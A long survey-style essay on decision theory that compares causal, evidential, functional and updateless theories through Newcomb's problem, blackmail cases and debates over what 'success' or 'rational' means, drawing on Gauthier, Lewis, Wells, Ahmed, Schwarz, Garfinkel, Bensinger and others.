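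### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Three earlier philosophers tried to connect rationality more closely with success, and each had trouble saying from what point in time we should judge a plan.

David Gauthier, Parfit's opponent in the robbery case, proposed in effect that if following a plan maximizes expected utility at one time, the agent should carry it out later. He didn't say which earlier time counts. A one-boxing plan is best before the forecast and a two-boxing plan is best after it, so the proposal gives no definite answer in Newcomb's problem. In 1994 Gauthier retreated to a weaker view, that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never made it. A promise that gets a traveler rescued meets this condition, since he is better off even after he pays, but a threat that has failed to deter anyone usually doesn't, since carrying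 it out only adds to the agent's losses.

Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" judges a plan from the moment she actually resolves to follow it. If she hears about the predictor in advance, she can resolve to take one box and then do so. But in the usual story the agent learns of the forecast only when she is facing the boxes. She has made no resolution, so under McClennen's theory she should take both.

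Christopher Meacham removed the need for an actual resolution. In his cohesive decision theory, agents follow the strategy they would have chosen for themselves before they had any evidence. A comprehensive strategy CS assigns an act to every decision problem, and its value is:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w), summed over all possible worlds w

Here ic is the agent's initial credence function and u(w) is the utility of world w. The colon does not specify whether the connection between strategy and world is causal or evidential.

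Greene thinks this choice causes a problem. A success-first theory should recommend one-boxing, but it should also let people smoke in the "smoking lesion" case, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the evidential reading, cohesive decision theory tells people not to smoke. On the causal reading it lets them smoke, but its advice in Newcomb's problem then depends on the agent's probability, before any evidence, that the prediction is still to come. With a near-perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains about $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it is not, so the theory recommends one-boxing only if this probability exceeds about 0.1%. Greene doubts that anyone can say what the probability is, and thinks FDT might avoid the problem because it is not about causation or time.

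### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, turns the taunt into an argument:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT end up richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
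3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

A simpler version starts from the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return. Wells rejects that version because "expected return" here is the quantity that EDT maximizes, so the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. In the version above, both sides accept the first premise but disagree about the second.

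In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

Lewis wanted both sides to agree at least that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he regretfully concluded that one-boxers can deny this. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemned one-boxing, one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same goes for two-boxing. If EDT condemned neither choice, she would never leave a million, and EDT would favor taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. The new problem is therefore impossible. An agent can't knowingly face a problem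 in which only the choice that EDT condemns comes with riches, but a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem knows that only the choice that CDT condemns does. Lewis called the result a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its view of what the riches prove.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that, for any decision theory, someone could design a problem that rewards its followers. A predictor could, for example, give money only to followers of "alphabetical decision theory", who pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons, so she is punishing two-boxers, not rational agents.

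Greene agrees about the predictor but thinks Lewis may have meant something weaker: that she rewards one-boxing, which happens to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer doesn't refute this weaker claim. A two-boxer can grant that the predictor doesn't care about anyone's theory and still point out that most of the people who left with $1,000 had an empty box in front of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares use their answer to define a class of "fair" problems on which we can compare theories. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A problem is unfair if a predictor scans people's brains and fines the causal decision theorists, or pays people now for what they would do in some other problem. Greene's similar condition, theory-extensionality, requires that rewards and punishments not essentially refer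 to the theory an agent uses. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a difficulty with the definition of fairness. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, and a better test would have each agent play against a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such adjustments in general. They still want a formal criterion of fairness, and say they do not yet know what it would be for a decision theory to be optimal.

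The phrase "in that problem" is also ambiguous. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, when an agent finds the box empty, it is empty because of what the predictor expected her to do if she saw a million in it. If her problem is only what to do with an empty box, it is unfair, because the outcome depends on what she would do in a situation she isn't in. It is fair only if "the problem" includes both situations, but then we are already evaluating policies, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept that as a neutral test.

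### Equal opportunities

Wells develops Lewis's complaint with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque one holds the million if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box, everyone else tends to take both, and they all know their own eye color. The one-boxers get much richer, but nobody would conclude that they choose well. They are rich because they usually have a million in front of them, and they would be $1,000 richer if they took both boxes. Wells thinks the same explanation applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might rely on a brain scan instead of eye color.

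The comparison is fair about the contents of the boxes. But what a predictor finds in a scan presumably has something to do with how a person decides, while eye color does not. Advocates of FDT rely entirely on this difference.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers lack the opportunity to become rich. In Ahmed's example, Jones can press button O, which pays him $1,000, or button M, which normally pays nothing. A chip monitors his brain for a pattern that always appears a few seconds before he chooses M. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1 million. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he gets $1,000.

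This is a Newcomb problem in which M corresponds to one-boxing. Ahmed argues that Jones had the opportunity to press M, since nobody would have stopped him. But he had no opportunity to press M without getting a million, because Black was ready to prevent that, so he had an opportunity to get a million. The argument relies on a view from the free will debate, that a person like Black can take away an opportunity just by standing ready to intervene. Ahmed claims only that people who hold this view can't also use the opportunity defense, so two-boxers can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the view.

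### Turning the argument against EDT

Wells thinks average wealth can be relevant but is a poor guide when people have unequal opportunities. He therefore constructs a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin determines the opportunities and evidential decision theory still does worse.

A coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor forecasts which the agent will do and then turns a light on or off. She turns it on if the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to buy it. In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

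Paying for the box seems pointless, since it costs $3,000 and doesn't change what is inside. But here are the values that EDT assigns once the agent has seen the light, if the predictor is perfect:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and the agent buys, the predictor must have expected her to buy. Given that prediction, the light would be off if the box contained the invoice, so the box must contain the check, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the invoice. Similar reasoning favors buying when the light is off.

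An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy regardless of what she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 overall on average. A CDT agent pays no fee and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, gaining $1,000 on average. The coin gives both agents the check half the time, so Wells concludes that the CDT agent is richer because she makes better decisions.

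Arif Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has presented a single decision problem in which EDT does worse. According to Ahmed, Wells's example yields four different problems, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT do worse than followers of EDT, although both have equal opportunities.

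Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes the objection to be that an EDT agent at the first stage expects to use EDT later and a CDT agent expects to use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen and comparing them is unfair. Weatherson answers that the same is true in the original Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the one-boxers' own argument fails too. This reply seems right, but it helps Wells only against people who accept the original argument, since others can reject both comparisons.

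Weatherson also has an example that avoids Ahmed's objection. Chooser sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who has not seen the coin but has accurately predicted Chooser's strategy, then guesses the result. The payoffs to Chooser are:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
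| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce Up on heads. On tails, EDT recommends Down, because an agent who announces Down can expect Demon to have predicted it and to guess tails, for a payoff of 44. But this strategy tells Demon how the coin landed, so the agent never gets the 400 and the average payoff is 42. Causal decision theorists disagree about such cases, but Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up on tails too. Demon then learns nothing from the announcement and has to guess at random, which makes the average payoff 127.

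If the 400 were reduced to less than 60, EDT would do better on average, though neither theory's advice would change. The two theories differ only about what to do on tails, and this payoff is available only on heads. So which theory is more successful depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson takes this as evidence that average wealth is a bad way to decide between theories that, like EDT and CDT, judge a choice only by what can still happen. The objection doesn't apply to theories like FDT, which take into account how an agent would have acted in other situations.

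### Which agents to compare

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica says her riches show that she chose well. Chloe reminds her of Fred, who played a game in which both boxes were transparent. He saw a million, left the $1,000 behind and ended up richer than Erica did in the same game. Erica doesn't think Fred chose well. She replies that the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices. Chloe thinks it is just as unfair to compare people who have different amounts of money in front of them.

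They both want to measure success, but they disagree about whom to compare. With a 99% predictor, and assuming that an agent who sees no million takes the $1,000, the options are:

| What we compare | Standard problem: one box | Standard problem: both | Agent sees the million: leave the $1,000 | Agent sees the million: take everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the same evidence who makes each choice | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
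| Agents whose opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agents whose opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | (does not arise) | (does not arise) |
| Policies, averaged from before the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The first comparison favors taking one box in the standard problem and everything in the transparent one, as EDT recommends. Comparing agents with the same box contents favors taking everything in both problems, as CDT recommends. Comparing policies from before the forecast favors leaving the $1,000 in both problems, as UDT recommends. Each side can therefore say that its theory is the most successful. They can all agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which row to use.

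Looking at a whole life doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an agent will face ten standard Newcomb problems and must choose one policy now for all of them. If all ten predictions are still to be made, always one-boxing has an expected value of $9.9 million, against $110,000 for always two-boxing. If all ten have already been made, two-boxing is better by $10,000 on a causal calculation. If just one is still to be made, one-boxing is better by $970,000. So we have to specify when a life starts and whether to credit a policy with predictions it did not cause.

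Comparing people with equal opportunities is also difficult. In another of Gallow's games, there is $100 behind whichever of two doors a predictor expects the player not to choose, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 in the same circumstances by picking the white one. The same is true of someone who always picks white, with the doors reversed, so both choices are irrational by this standard. Gallow has Chloe look for a better way to equalize opportunities, and Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run rather than how much they end up with.

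"Success" is no clearer than "rational" until we specify a comparison. Specifying one makes the dispute easier to state, since everyone can see which number each side wants to maximize, but it doesn't give either side a reason to care about the other's number.

### "Winning isn't enough"

The AI safety researchers Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, reach a similar conclusion about "winning", the word that people around LessWrong tend to use. They often hear that we can choose between CDT, EDT and their rivals by picking whichever gets the most utility. They consider four things that "winning" could mean and argue that none settles which norms to adopt:

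- *Avoiding strategies that are certain to be worse than some alternative.* Almost everyone accepts this, but it rules out very little. Agents can avoid sure losses with many different sets of beliefs, and even without precise probabilities.
- *Performing well in the long run.* Proofs that a method converges on good results assume that the agent can keep trying and can observe how well it did. Neither holds for decisions with irreversible effects on the far future.
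- *Doing what has worked before.* Past success matters only if the same mechanisms are still at work. We need some reason to believe that they are, and if that reason is just another track record, we face a regress.
- *Matching our intuitions about how to behave.* People sometimes say a theory "wins" because it refuses to pay a blackmailer. But if acts matter only for their consequences, the fact that a theory recommends a particular act is not itself a measure of success.

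In a comment on the post, DiGiovanni sums up the objection by saying that every version of "performing better" they know of is incomplete, a poor proxy for what we care about, or dependent on further assumptions. The two authors think we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They compare this to ethics, where people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling even if no objective standard settles the matter.

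Much of *Winning isn't enough* is about beliefs, but its first point applies directly to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, the two-boxer's extra $1,000 and the one-boxer's million are both certain, so each can say that the other's choice is certain to be worse.

One commenter objected that "winning" is still a good way to see what is wrong with two-boxing. An agent's choice can affect which situations it ends up in, so a strategy that looks dominated may win by preventing the situation in which it would lose. That is a good reason to want the strategy in advance. But an agent who already sees a million dollars in a transparent box can't prevent anything by leaving the other $1,000 behind. To leave it, she needs a reason to care how her policy does in situations she now knows are not actual. DiGiovanni, in another comment, says he cares only about the real world and sees no independent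 reason to accept norms that require consistency over time. Someone who would leave the $1,000 has to disagree with him about that, even if they agree on what "winning" means.

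## The view that there is one question and the theories disagree about it

An agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box can ask "What should I do?" without having heard of criteria, procedures or measures of success. CDT and EDT recommend also taking the $1,000 in the other box, while FDT and UDT recommend leaving it. People who think the dispute is substantive consider this enough to show that it is, because the theories give incompatible answers about a single agent's choice.

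Garfinkel's labels, R_CDT and P_CDT, help identify one way people talk past each other, but he never thought this accounted for the whole dispute. *Realism and Rationality* (Garfinkel 2019) starts from the fact that everyone sometimes asks "What should I do?" Someone considering a job in a new city has to weigh a partner's preferences against their own, and safety against risk, and reasons as if the question had an answer. Garfinkel treats decision theories as rival claims about what makes an act the one a person should take, particularly when the outcome is uncertain.

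Garfinkel points out that defenders of CDT and EDT agree about how any given agent will behave, what would result from giving it a certain algorithm, and how much money different agents tend to earn in Newcomb's problem. He concludes that their dispute is substantive, even though so much agreement can make it look verbal, because they disagree about a separate, normative question that facts about behavior and earnings don't answer.

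His best argument for this is Parfit's triviality objection. Suppose the devil offers a gamble to a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. If he accepts, he will certainly suffer a year of torture. In return, he gets a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive, so one theorist, who believes in maximizing expected value, says he should accept. Another, who thinks it is rational to avoid such risks, says he shouldn't, because he will almost certainly get nothing for his suffering.

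If "he should accept" means "accepting maximizes expected value", then the first theorist is stating a tautology, and the second is denying the result of a calculation that both have done correctly. Neither description seems fair. Defining "should" as "what someone acting in a winning way would do" doesn't help, because the gamble may win or lose, and changing the definition to "maximizes expected winning" brings back the tautology.

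In Newcomb's problem, both sides can work out how each choice scores on the causal and evidential formulas, and they still disagree about which choice one should make. This is good evidence that they don't use "should" as shorthand for their own formulas. It is weaker evidence that their question has a correct answer, since people can also use "should" to express conflicting plans.

Bensinger, on the other side of the 2019 exchange, also thought that the disagreement was less about definitions than about which considerations people find compelling. One-boxers are impressed that FDT and UDT get more utility on the whole, while two-boxers focus on the fact that the money is already in front of them and it is too late for one-boxing to get them any more.

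### Schwarz's review of FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Decision theorists standardly believe that people would sometimes be better off irrational. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as disagreeing, and as holding that the supposedly irrational choice in such cases is rational.

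In one of Schwarz's examples, a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The man is sure that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such demands. Schwarz replies that this man has already received one, so he can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse, and he expects Yudkowsky and Soares to call it irrational to pay. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

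The review describes a way the dispute could still be verbal. In one popular version of CDT, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent did it. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if FDT used the same rule and differed from CDT only about what would happen. On that reading, if an agent looking at an empty box took only that box, she would find a million in it. FDT would then be a version of CDT with a surprising view about English conditionals, and the long-run earnings of one-boxers would be irrelevant to whether that view is true.

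Schwarz thinks blackmail cases rule out the reading on which CDT and FDT disagree about the meaning of "would". FDT favors refusing a blackmailer's demand because agents who refuse mostly don't receive one. It therefore evaluates refusing by considering situations in which there is no demand to refuse, and "if he were to refuse" can't refer to those situations. Schwarz suggests stating FDT more clearly by saying that, to evaluate an act, an agent should suppose that FDT outputs that act for the problem. On this version, CDT and FDT disagree about what an agent should suppose when evaluating an act.

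Schwarz also doubts that anyone knows how to suppose that FDT outputs something it doesn't. If FDT outputs one-boxing, "FDT outputs two-boxing" is a mathematical falsehood, and in mathematics everything follows from a falsehood. Mathematicians use this when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that the box was empty and that it held a million. This is a serious objection to FDT as it stands, but it supports the view that there is one question. Schwarz is complaining that FDT's answer is incomplete, which would be odd if FDT were answering a different question.

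In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. The supposition that FDT recommends against having children also covers the father's choice, so under it the man might well not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. A causal decision theorist in his position has none and lives much better. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

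### Two principles that conflict

Garfinkel named two principles that people on each side seem to rely on:

- *Don't Make Things Worse*: it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse.
- *No Self-Effacement*: the correct theory of rational choice does not tell agents to abandon it.

The first closely resembles *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The principle requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy it, since such an agent doesn't need expected utilities. He answers the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain by saying that a similar principle would cover agents who are nearly certain.

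"Definitely" in Guaranteed Payoffs can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the principle doesn't apply to the standard Newcomb's problem, because the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box. EDT therefore satisfies it, as CDT does. On the broader reading, one-boxing definitely makes things worse, because it leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than two-boxing would have, whatever the box contains. The principle then becomes the dominance argument again, and EDT violates it. The narrower reading is safer, since it doesn't assume that evidential decision theorists are wrong. On that reading, the principle counts only against theories like FDT and UDT.

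Those theories violate it less often than one might expect. MacAskill suggested that an agent who evaluates choices by its original beliefs would order an avocado sandwich, which it once expected to prefer, even after learning that it likes hummus better. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who defends UDT, replied in a comment that UDT evaluates policies, and that even by the original beliefs the best policy is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Using the original beliefs therefore doesn't change which sandwich the agent orders, but it matters in cases like blackmail, where what happens to an agent depends on what it would do in other circumstances.

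An example shows why no theory can satisfy both of Garfinkel's principles. On Monday, an agent who follows some theory T can take a free pill that will make her refuse all blackmail. On Tuesday, a perfect predictor examines her and sends a demand if and only if she would pay. If a demand arrives on Wednesday, she can either pay $100 or refuse and lose $1,000. She knows all this and cares only about money.

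| | With the demand in her hand | Viewed from Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse | −$1,000 | $0 |

1. Once she has the demand, refusing will definitely leave her $900 worse off than paying. If T satisfies Don't Make Things Worse, it tells her to pay.
2. If she is still following T on Wednesday, she will therefore pay. The predictor will foresee this and send the demand, and she will lose $100.
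3. If she takes the pill on Monday, she will get no demand and lose nothing. Not taking it will definitely make things worse, so T tells her to take it.
4. Taking the pill turns her into someone who does not follow T. T therefore violates No Self-Effacement.

The argument does not depend on whether T is causal or evidential. Defenders of FDT and UDT can avoid its conclusion only by denying that she should pay in step 1.

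With a perfect predictor, no refuser receives a demand. One commenter on Schwarz's review objected that this makes most of the cases in which FDT does worse impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors are reliable but not perfect. If the predictor in the example is right 99% of the time, payers lose $99 on average and refusers lose $10, so all four theories still favor the pill on Monday. But some refusers now get a demand, and they lose $1,000 when they could have paid $100.

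### Which principle to give up

Garfinkel keeps Don't Make Things Worse and gives up No Self-Effacement. He observes that people often expect anything with one property to have two others, and then discover that those two conflict. For example, someone might believe that ethical acts always maximize happiness and never involve torture, and then think of a case in which only torture would prevent a disaster. The natural reaction is to drop one of these beliefs and still think that some acts are ethical. Likewise, he thinks it reasonable to keep believing that there is a correct criterion of rational choice and accept that it may be self-effacing.

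Garfinkel gives up this principle in particular because of a comparison with utilitarianism. Many people regard utilitarianism as self-effacing, because trying to apply it directly can do less good, but few philosophers think this proves it false. He sees no reason why self-effacement should refute a theory of rational choice if it doesn't refute a moral theory.

The comparison shows that a self-effacing theory needn't contradict itself, but the two cases may not be equally harmless. A utilitarian who follows the rule "almost never lie" can still use utilitarianism to check occasionally whether the rule does good. Bensinger argued that an agent who starts with CDT has to abandon it entirely rather than keep it in reserve like this. A good predictor would foresee any plan to reconsider once the demand arrives. But utilitarians have the same problem if people distrust them for keeping utilitarianism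 in reserve, so the two cases may differ only in degree.

Bensinger's main objection was that Don't Make Things Worse fails by its own standard, because following it as a general policy makes things worse. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and people who refuse to pay end up $100 ahead when she is right and $1,000 behind when she is wrong, so a policy of paying gives up a likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss.

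This isn't decisive, because the principle applies to decisions rather than policies. An agent who applies it on Monday takes the pill and gets the benefit of being a refuser. The conflict remains for someone who first hears of the predictor when she opens the demand, when it is too late to change which policy the predictor found. Bensinger's argument gives her a reason to refuse only if the value of a policy is a reason to act on it after it has failed to prevent the demand. Garfinkel doesn't accept that it is, and he took the argument to show only that R_CDT is self-effacing, which he had already granted.

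Bensinger also thought that the replacement CDT recommends is ugly. A CDT agent who modifies herself at 20 has a reason to cooperate with copies made of her later, but not with copies that already exist. In his example of a voting dilemma, she would coordinate with her friends because of a summer they spent discussing voting after her twentieth birthday, but not because of the childhood they spent with the same teachers. Garfinkel replied that she wouldn't coordinate because of either similarity, since changing herself doesn't cause her friends to vote differently. Garfinkel seems to be right about the friends, but Bensinger's point that the date matters still holds for copies and forecasts. Bensinger thought that an agent who has given up this much of CDT might as well adopt UDT. Garfinkel answered that he doesn't think the recommended procedure's elegance is very relevant to whether the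 criterion is correct.

No Self-Effacement also needs some restriction, because almost any theory could be self-effacing in a sufficiently hostile world. If someone punishes the followers of T severely enough, and T recommends acts with good effects, then T will recommend that they stop following it. Schwarz describes a milder example, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes are as usual, but the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would *two-box* in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Agents who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this is no more far-fetched or unfair than the original.

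Newcomb's Revenge differs from Newcomb's Problem because its payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as unfair. A commenter on Schwarz's post also reasonably replied that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. But this is a fact about our world, and it supports the claim that being a one-boxer is usually beneficial. Schwarz could accept that claim without changing his mind about what to do in front of the boxes.

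FDT can be self-effacing even without anyone rewarding two-boxers or punishing FDT agents. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, someone copies an agent and then makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role and must cooperate or defect without communicating:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
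| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

In the main version of FDT in the 2017 paper, an agent supposes a different output only for agents who have made the same observations. The guard and the inmate have observed different things, so each treats the other's choice as independent and defects. Their average payoff is −0.5. It would be 3.5 if both had a policy of cooperating in either role, so an agent who expected to play this game would want to stop following FDT beforehand. A reader pointed out that the version of FDT in the paper's footnote, which chooses whole policies, avoids the problem, and the post's author agreed. But Yudkowsky and Soares had criticized CDT for this kind of self-effacement, and by that standard the main version of FDT fails too.

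### What the view assumes

If there is one question, both sides must mean the same thing by "ought" or "should". We can partly check this by asking what each would advise a person who has already received the demand. Schwarz can agree with an advocate of FDT who says only that it is good to be the kind of person who refuses. But if the advocate tells her to refuse now, they disagree about what she should do. Bensinger's remarks about the criterion of rightness suggest that he would tell her to refuse.

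Stipulating that there is one question does little to settle the dispute. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a forum post from June 2026, declares that decision theories are about which decisions are wise and sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory". But an advocate of FDT can accept this definition and still maintain that leaving the $1,000 is the wise and sensible decision.

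Defenders of this view also need a way to find out which answer is correct, and in practice they rely on intuitions about principles and cases. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment uses these intuitions much as a scientist uses data. Kment takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and some of Ahmed's examples to support EDT, and concludes that we need a new theory to get all the cases right. Schwarz thinks a counterintuitive theory needs better arguments than an intuitive one, and that FDT doesn't have them.

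This evidence may not settle much. In his review, Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same about EDT. If experts' intuitions match their theories this closely, those intuitions are poor evidence for choosing between the theories. Other people's intuitions may not help Schwarz either. He has said he would bet that most people share his view of the transparent boxes. But when he later taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. This was only one class, and the discussion may have influenced the students.

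Intuitions can also depend on details that are supposed to be irrelevant. Bensinger suggested that people find one-boxing more compelling when the larger prize includes the life of their own child. Schwarz suspects that much of the appeal of FDT comes from imagining people who care only about money or time in prison. Real people also care about others and about their own integrity. Someone who is too proud to give in to blackmail may be right to refuse even by CDT's standard, because he would lose something he values by paying. A reader who pictures such a person will think he should refuse, but this is not evidence against CDT.

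Bensinger raised the more basic question of what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. If two alien species disagreed about how many protons a carbon atom has, or how pawns move in chess, we could examine carbon or consult the rules. He could find nothing comparable for this principle, and the arguments he had seen for CDT struck him as either circular or based on a feeling that it is right. Garfinkel conceded that he could offer little more than intuition for preferring the principle to its rival. In *Realism and Rationality*, he also endorses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that evolution did not select our normative intuitions for accuracy, so it is hard to explain why they would match any normative facts. That argument undermines the intuitions on both sides, including his own.

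### Recent arguments from dominance

The dispute between CDT and EDT remains unresolved. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls it a stalemate. *Tournament Decision Theory* also describes it as unsettled, and says that dominance reasoning still draws people to CDT while counterexamples to CDT accumulate. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still introduces Newcomb's problem through Nozick's two seemingly valid arguments.

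Vassend tries to get around the stalemate by setting Newcomb cases aside. Sometimes the best option is clearly an act that has no influence on the outcome we want, such as doing nothing when every alternative would do harm. Vassend argues that EDT can't represent this. An agent's overall probability of a good outcome is a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If doing nothing leaves the probability at that average, then either some other act is better or all of them are equally good. An evidential decision theorist could answer that doing nothing is good news compared with the average, and that "best" requires nothing more. This wouldn't satisfy Vassend, who wants a theory to capture the reasons for a choice as well as the verdict. But even if he is right, a one-boxer can accept that causal reasoning is sometimes indispensable and still take one box.

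Spencer and Wells accept two-boxing but challenge the usual argument for it more directly. Their *Why Take Both Boxes?* argues that the causal dominance principle is false and offers counterexamples. They replace it with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value, which is roughly what an act is worth given how things in fact stand. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always has the higher actual value, because it yields an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. This may be a better argument for people who already judge a choice by what it yields given the contents of the boxes, but one-boxers have long known about the extra $1,000 and deny that it decides the matter.

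## The view that the dispute is over which concept of rationality to use

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that people can mean different things by a word and still have a real disagreement, because they can disagree about what the word should mean. If they are right, the fact that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "rational", though people who think the two sides are answering a single question often reason this way. The two sides may instead be disagreeing about which concept of rationality to use, and that dispute may still be worth having.

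### Arguing about a word by using it

One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples comes from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a debate on sports radio about a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century. In a simplified version, one speaker says the racehorse Secretariat is an athlete and another says he isn't. Both know how fast and strong he was and which races he won. Suppose the first speaker always applies "athlete" to animals as well as people, and the second never does. Then it is natural to think that they mean different things by the word and that each is saying something true.

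They still disagree, because each also implies a view about whether people should use "athlete" for horses, and the two views conflict. Athletes receive a certain kind of admiration, and the speakers probably differ over whether a horse should receive it. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a disagreement about how people ought to use a word, carried on by using the word.

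A metalinguistic negotiation is different from a misunderstanding. If a Briton says that burgers come with chips and an American denies it, they may only need to learn that the Briton means french fries and the American means crisps. But if they both work for a catering company, know about the difference, and are arguing over how to use "chips" on the menu, they still have something to settle, because their clients will read it.

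Plunkett and Sundell don't insist that any particular normative dispute works like this. They claim only that a real disagreement isn't enough to show that the parties mean the same thing by their words.

### What people do with the word "rational"

If a two-boxer uses "rational" for the act with the best expected effects, and a one-boxer uses it for the act that would be the best news, both say something true about Newcomb's problem. But whatever people mean by the word, they usually stop considering an option they conclude is irrational, advise others against it and think less of those who choose it. So the two sides can still disagree about which standard should guide choice, praise and advice.

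A law might require guardians to make rational choices for the children in their care. If a guardian faced Newcomb's problem on a child's behalf, took one box and found it empty, a court would have to decide whether she broke the law. The judges may agree about every probability and about how both choices score on both formulas, but they would still have to decide which standard "rational" will stand for. Their decision would affect whether this guardian is liable and what later guardians do. So even if Christiano is right that part of the dispute is semantic, settling that part may not be pointless.

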